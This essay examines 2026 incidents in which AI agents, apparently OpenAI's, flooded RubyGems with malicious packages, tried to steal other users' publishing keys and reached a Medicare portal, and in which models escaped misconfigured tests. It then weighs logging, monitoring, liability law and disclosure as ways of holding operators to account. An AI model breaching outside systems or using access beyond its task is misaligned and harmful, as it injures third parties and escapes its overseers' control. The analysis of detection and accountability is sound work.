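RubyGems distributes packages for the programming language Ruby. On May 11 the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages there, according to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. By the next day RubyGems had suspended new sign-ups, which stayed closed for four days. Detection was fast, but the people defending the site did not know who was attacking it.

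On September 11, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They worked from the packages, which anyone could download, and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists their evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in the name or as the author, and 1,397 mentioned a web-retrieval service that agents had also used heavily on a German wiki. The agents sought similar kinds of files in both cases, and 49 of the files were the same.

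The "oai" label is weak evidence because anybody can type it. The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that shares the report's title, is most convinced by the resemblance to the wiki case, since OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. After the researchers notified OpenAI, the company admitted that its agents had used RubyGems, as Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports. The admission settled whose agents they were, which the public packages alone could not do.

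OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign and the information they retrieved as public. Much of the information was public, including documents from British local councils that the agents fetched for spreadsheets and reports. But the agents also tried to steal other users' keys, which would have let them publish packages in those users' names. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems' reviews found no sign that anyone had exploited this weakness, though the researchers say they can't rule it out. Most of these runs would have complied with a rule about confidential data but broken a rule about where an agent may create accounts or publish files.

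RubyGems did not know about the weakness the agents tried to use on May 12 until July, when others found it independently. By then, the evidence had been in public packages for two months.

After RubyGems closed and then reopened sign-ups, agents published another 88 packages up to June 18, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio*. RubyGems could remove packages and block accounts, but only the operator could stop the agents, and RubyGems didn't know whom to contact.

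OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role before the researchers came forward, as far as they could learn from people in the RubyGems community. Willison sees two explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the episode in its logs after the Hugging Face case, or it knew and kept quiet. The timeline in OpenAI's August report slightly supports the first explanation. It dates the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform to May 26, two weeks after the flood of packages at RubyGems. The timeline may cover only events related to Hugging Face, but if it covers all activity by OpenAI's agents, the company's investigators had missed more than 2,000 packages.

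### Medicare, Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, which was 84 days after the access. Between 10 and 40 of those days came after OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. Better records could have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but the delay after that depended on how quickly the company decided to tell anyone. If the agents' task gave them no reason to visit a government health portal, a check against a list of approved addresses would have flagged the visit the same day.

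Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company revealed a fourth incident in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Engadget reports that several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have blamed escapes from tests on a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that runs tests for them. If a configuration is wrong, a rule copied from it will be wrong too. For example, if a test accidentally gives an agent open internet access and the checking program takes its list of permitted addresses from the same settings, every contact the agent makes will comply with the rule. The rule has to come from a separate statement of what the test was meant to cover.

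The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was in the easiest position. During its test runs of July 25 to 28, monitoring caught unusual outbound traffic. The Institute both ran the agents and had the network records, so nobody had to work out whose agents they were. A simple rule about traffic suits this case well, at least for noticing that something had gone wrong.

The fast and slow cases differed mainly in who could compare records from both ends of an action. The UK institute ran the agents and monitored their traffic itself. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records from one end, and they connected the cases on the day they compared their findings. At RubyGems, the victim had plenty of evidence and OpenAI presumably had logs, but nobody compared them for four months. The victims' records were good enough to detect two of the attacks quickly but not to identify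 the operator, and the operators did not investigate until something else prompted them.

### The incidents nobody found

Every case here became known because someone noticed a trace and followed it up. The agents at RubyGems did little to conceal themselves, and some put words such as "hack" and "evil" in their file names. At Hugging Face, the agents took thousands of recorded actions. A quieter agent that logged in once with a valid password, read a few files and left might not be counted. Punto Informatico, citing the Wall Street Journal, counts the RubyGems attack as the seventh known attack by OpenAI's agents and says many security experts expect more to emerge. We therefore cannot estimate from these incidents what share of violations the records reveal, because undetected violations are missing from the total.

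The incidents are also a poor sample of how companies use agents. Most of the agents were being tested or trained at large developers, some with safeguards deliberately turned off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. Ordinary business agents may therefore behave this way much less often.

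An ordinary business would find such an incident harder to investigate than METR did. METR had the agents' full reasoning, the message board, nine OpenAI researchers to question and $400,000 of computing credits. A company whose purchasing agent misbehaves may have only a list of tool calls, no access to the model's reasoning, and a supplier that is slow to reply. If its agent did something at another firm, that firm might see only a login from an unfamiliar address, and three outside researchers would be unlikely to spend time finding out whose it was.

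## Does finding a violation make anyone answer for it?

Finding a violation makes someone answer for it only if a party with power over the operator learns of it, demands an explanation and imposes a consequence. That power comes from laws, contracts and institutions, and much of the relevant law is unfinished. The European Union's logging duties for high-risk AI do not apply until December 2027, and the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents.

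### An actor, a forum and consequences

The stronger sense of accountability introduced earlier follows a 2007 account by the political scientist Mark Bovens. In that account, an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum and may face consequences. The forum is a person or body entitled to question and judge the actor, such as a court, a regulator or a company's board.

In the earlier example, Priya asked her company's assistant to email a client, a supplier's agent took over the task, and the email went out with another client's figures in it. A good log and a clear rule would provide only part of what Bovens requires.

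| Part of accountability | What the log and the rule supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The systems and accounts that took part | A law or contract that makes a particular company responsible for them |
| An explanation | The order of events and approvals | A duty to explain them to someone outside |
| A judgement | Whether the email broke a written rule | A forum that can also decide whether the rule was good enough |
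| Consequences | Evidence of what went wrong | The power to order compensation, a penalty or a change |

Inside a company, the forum is usually a manager, who can act on a finding the same day. But she has power mainly over the company's own staff, who may have had little to do with the mistake.

### Many contributors and the nearest employee

Besides Priya and the two agents, the publisher of the mail skill and whoever let several tools share Tom's password also contributed to the email. When many people each contribute a little to a bad result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the whole. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

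The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that people blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over what happened. She called that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew on accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447, long before companies used language-model agents.

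Logs of agents' actions could make this worse. If a manager approved Priya's email, the trace contains the manager's name and the exact time, but no entry for the decision to share a password or for how the supplier trained its agent. If the manager has to approve 200 emails in an eight-hour day, she has at most 2.4 minutes for each. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit and fatigue, and that a human reviewer may see only a summary written by the agent she is supposed to be checking.

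A fairer record would include what the manager saw, how many other requests she had that day and whether she had the authority to refuse. Without those details, an investigator who looks only at the trace will find a valid approval and a person to blame for it.

### Who has to keep and disclose records?

Few of the current documents on record-keeping are both binding and specific about an agent's individual actions.

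| Document | Legal force | Does it reach individual actions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Binding, but not yet applicable | Partly, through logs of events in high-risk systems |
| 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms | Guidance | Yes, it suggests that firms track them |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Yes, in general terms |
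| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | No, it concerns audits of developers' safety |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | US bill | Only through guidelines on action logs |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026, part of the EU's "Digital Omnibus", postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

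These duties would leave gaps in Priya's case. An assistant that emails account summaries would not normally count as high-risk, so these articles would not require anyone to keep logs. Even for a high-risk system, the Act mostly doesn't specify which fields a log must contain, so a provider could comply without recording each approval or hand-off. Each company keeps only the logs it controls, and none has to assemble the whole chain. If someone discovers the harm after seven months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

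Article 26 offers some protection against the moral crumple zone. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager with two minutes per email could argue that her employer had not met this requirement.

The guidance goes into more detail about agents but gives an injured person nothing to enforce. FINRA warns in its report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do. The report creates no new duties, though brokers' existing duties to supervise their business and keep records still apply. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary. Scientists, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents. They considered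 some of the ten well established, but thought practices for systems of several agents needed further research.

In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write guidelines on monitoring agents and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions. Gottheimer, quoted in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), complained that nobody can see the agents on their networks or verify who built them. The guidelines could give companies a common log format, which would make it easier to combine records from several companies, but they would not oblige anyone to hand those records over.

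The White House accord asks developers to have internal and external auditors assess safety. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). A stricter proposal may follow in the House, where Representative Lori Trahan plans to expand the reporting of safety incidents in a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Incident reports would help outsiders learn of a case like the one at RubyGems, but most everyday violations, including Priya's email, would probably be too small to report.

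### Who is liable?

A company can already be liable for what its agent does. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't escape liability by arguing that its agent acted independently. Under a law that nearly every state has adopted, an agent can also bind the company to a contract that no person reviewed.

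In the best-known early case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so he did not depend on the airline's logs. But the client whose figures went to a stranger in Priya's email would have no screenshot and might not know that the email existed.

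Two US rulings have since let claims proceed against companies that make AI products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a supplier of hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Neither ruling decided that the company was liable, and neither case was about an AI agent's tool calls.

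How much a trace helps depends on the legal claim.

| Claim | What the injured party has to show | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Its policies, tests and earlier alerts |
| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | The trace and the product's design |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law | Intentional access without authorisation, and a loss of at least $5,000 for a private claim | Evidence of what people at the company knew and intended |

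The requirement of intent is a serious obstacle when an agent breaks into a system and its operator has no idea. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026 to deal with this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

- The CFAA would apply to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
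- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting such offences.

In this summary, the first provision attributes recklessness to the agent. But when Hawley previewed the bill, he spoke of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The difference could matter in court, because recklessness normally means a person knew of a risk and ignored it. An agent's trace might show that it took a risk, but proving that the operator was reckless would require evidence about the people involved.

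Under a law like this one, records of how a developer handled earlier alerts could help show that it "had reason to know". For example, OpenAI's staff investigated an accurate alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the test continue. But using these records as evidence also gives companies an incentive to monitor less, since they would then have fewer warnings on file. The "had reason to know" standard reduces that incentive, and a separate duty to keep records would reduce it further.

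The bill has not become law. Senators had introduced it by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on November 9. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government. Even if the bill passed, it would cover only hacking, so Priya's email would still fall under contract, negligence or privacy law.

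While Congress considers more liability for AI companies, suppliers can use contracts to reduce their own. Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. A contract binds only the parties to it, so the second client could still sue the supplier. But if the client sued Priya's company, the company might have to pay the whole amount, even if a trace proved that the supplier's agent had added the wrong figures. An operator should therefore read its contracts before paying to trace blame to suppliers.

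A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would change this. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that the draft would make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. Developers and deployers that both contributed to a harm would also be jointly and severally liable, so the injured party could collect the full amount from either. This would largely solve the problem of many hands for the second client, who would not need to know which company made which mistake. The companies could then use their logs to divide the cost between themselves.

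The incidents of 2026 have led to lawsuits. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Neither plaintiff is a company whose systems the agents entered. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit and cites its published technical report in its defence, so a detailed account of an incident can help the company that wrote it as well as the people suing it.

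### Is a check after the fact too late?

An auditor who finds Priya's email cannot undo the disclosure of the figures. Shi and DiFranzo object to relying on records for this reason. If monitoring shows only what an agent has already done, people have to check its work when it may be too late to change the result. The operator gains from the reduced supervision, while users and other affected people have to prove that something went wrong.

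The objection is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse. A company can restore a file that an agent edited by mistake. If an agent cancels a nonrefundable ticket, the company can at least pay compensation. It has no good remedy for a disclosed secret. Shi and DiFranzo recommend more evidence and independent review before actions whose effects would be hard to repair. Difficulty of repair is a sensible basis for deciding which actions to block or hold and which to check later.

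But people can't review everything beforehand. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing in September that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A later check can find some of the violations those monitors also miss. The operator can then correct the harm where possible and add a runtime rule. Both methods can also use the same evidence, since a program that blocks actions can record every attempt and decision, as Aegis does.

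Later checks might also deter carelessness. Hawley predicts that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to developing and training their models if they were liable for the harm agents cause. A simple calculation shows what this depends on:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of tracing it to the company × chance of liability × size of the penalty

Suppose a company can prevent one violation a year with a safeguard that costs $1 million. The penalty is $10 million, and the chances are 60%, 50% and 20%. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 million = $600,000, so a company that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard. Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty to $1 million, and the company would break even. Raising the chance of liability to 50%, with detection still at 60%, would raise it to $1.5 million. These numbers are invented and leave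 out lost customers and bad publicity, but whatever the numbers, the expected penalty is zero if the chance of liability is zero, even with a perfect log.

Deterrence works on the people who build and run agents. The threat of a fine improves an agent's behavior only if it leads the developer to change the agent's training, instructions or permissions.

### Can operators certify themselves?

An operator that writes the rules, runs the check and announces the result is in effect certifying itself. Depositing a dated copy of the rules with an outsider can expose later changes, but someone still has to judge whether the rules were strict enough.

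Shi and DiFranzo want public documents to state who checks an action, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails. Only 4 of their 63 sources clearly described an independent checker, and rerunning the same model did not automatically count as independent. They also point out that a fixed test can be independent of the model without having any social authority. A program that checks for prior approval is an example, because the agent does not decide the verdict but the operator chose the rule.

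The work could be divided as it is in financial accounting, where companies keep their own books, but outside bodies write the accounting standards and outside auditors examine the accounts of large companies. For agents, a regulator or industry body could set minimum rules, such as recording every recipient and approval. Operators could add rules for their own business, and an outside auditor could test both sets of rules on known violations. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since auditors may be lenient towards a company that pays them.

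Rules that companies write for themselves can help hold them to account, because a company knows its own business best and a published rule commits it to something. Dickinson Wright notes that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that overstate how safe or accurate their AI is. A company that advertised full compliance while knowing that no action could break its rule might therefore face a claim of deception. The same risk may lead cautious companies to publish vague rules or none.

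### Records as surveillance of staff

The log that could help the second client also records what Priya asked for, how often she corrected the agent and how long her manager took to approve each request. Shi and DiFranzo cite Chappidi and colleagues (2025), who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. Only 9 of the 63 sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

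More detailed logging could make the company's records less complete if staff resist it. If they believe that managers use agent logs to rank them, some may switch to agents on personal accounts, where the company records nothing.

Some of the details that would protect an employee from unfair blame also reveal how she performs. A count of the manager's approvals would show that she had no time to read Priya's email, but it would also let her employer compare her speed with her colleagues'. A company can limit this by allowing auditors to see names only after they confirm a violation, and by banning the use of the logs in appraisals. Staff would need some way to check that the company keeps to the ban.

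### What can affected people see?

The second client did not assign the task, does not run the agent and has no account on either company's systems. To examine cases like this, Shi and DiFranzo follow an action through seven stages, from when it is permitted to when someone it affected challenges it. The table applies these stages to Priya's email and shows how many of their 63 sources clearly described each stage.

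| Stage | Sources | What the second client would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 17 | Who allowed the agent to use its figures? |
| Action | 40 | Which figures went out, and to whom? |
| Trace | 37 | Who holds the record, and for how long? |
| Checkpoint | 6 | Could anyone have stopped the email? |
| Validation | 4 | Has anyone independent checked the company's account? |
| Recovery | 2 | Has the recipient deleted the figures? |
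| Contestation | 1 | Who handles a complaint, and what can they order? |

Thirty of the sources clearly described effects on outsiders, so researchers and builders often recognise that other people can be harmed. One source clearly described a way to challenge an action. Another 28 partly described one but left out details such as who would review the complaint or what would happen next.

To hold anyone responsible, the second client has to know that something happened. Data breach laws can require notice when an agent exposes personal information, but they may not cover a company's sales figures. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity, according to Dickinson Wright, but outsiders have to rely on the company to find everyone affected. A client that sues can ask the court to order the disclosure of records, but it has to know about the email before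 it can sue.

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier that an affected person can quote in a complaint without access to the full trace. That person would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the company responsible and the available remedy. The operator would keep the evidence long enough for people to discover the harm, and preserve it once a dispute began. This seems practical, and it would reveal much less about Priya and the other client than a copy of the log would. But it depends on the company sending a notice, so a regulator would have to penalise companies that don't.

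The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would give agents a duty of loyalty to their users, according to a summary of the draft (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). That could help Priya if an agent worked against her interests, but it might not help the second client, who was not the agent's user. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes a House draft from October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. That would be more useful to outsiders like the second client, provided they could find out which developer to sue.

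### Evidence of an effect

Shi and DiFranzo did not measure whether logs and checks change how companies behave or help anyone get a remedy. Neither did the tests of rule checkers, model judges and attribution methods described earlier, which measured accuracy, speed or cost.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI investigated its records, gave its staff stricter instructions for handling alerts and notified outside parties. The records may have prompted some of this change, but the company was also facing press coverage, official scrutiny and lawsuits, so nobody can tell how much. In the RubyGems case, the public record had no visible effect on OpenAI until outside researchers contacted the company.

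Shi and DiFranzo suggest studies that could provide better evidence. Researchers could vary when a person has to approve an action and what she sees, then measure how many errors she catches and how quickly she tires of the requests. They could also follow complaints from people who never used the agent, to see whether those people learned of the action, found the responsible company and got a correction. A company that handles thousands of such complaints could give action identifiers to a random half of the people affected and compare how many in each half got a remedy.
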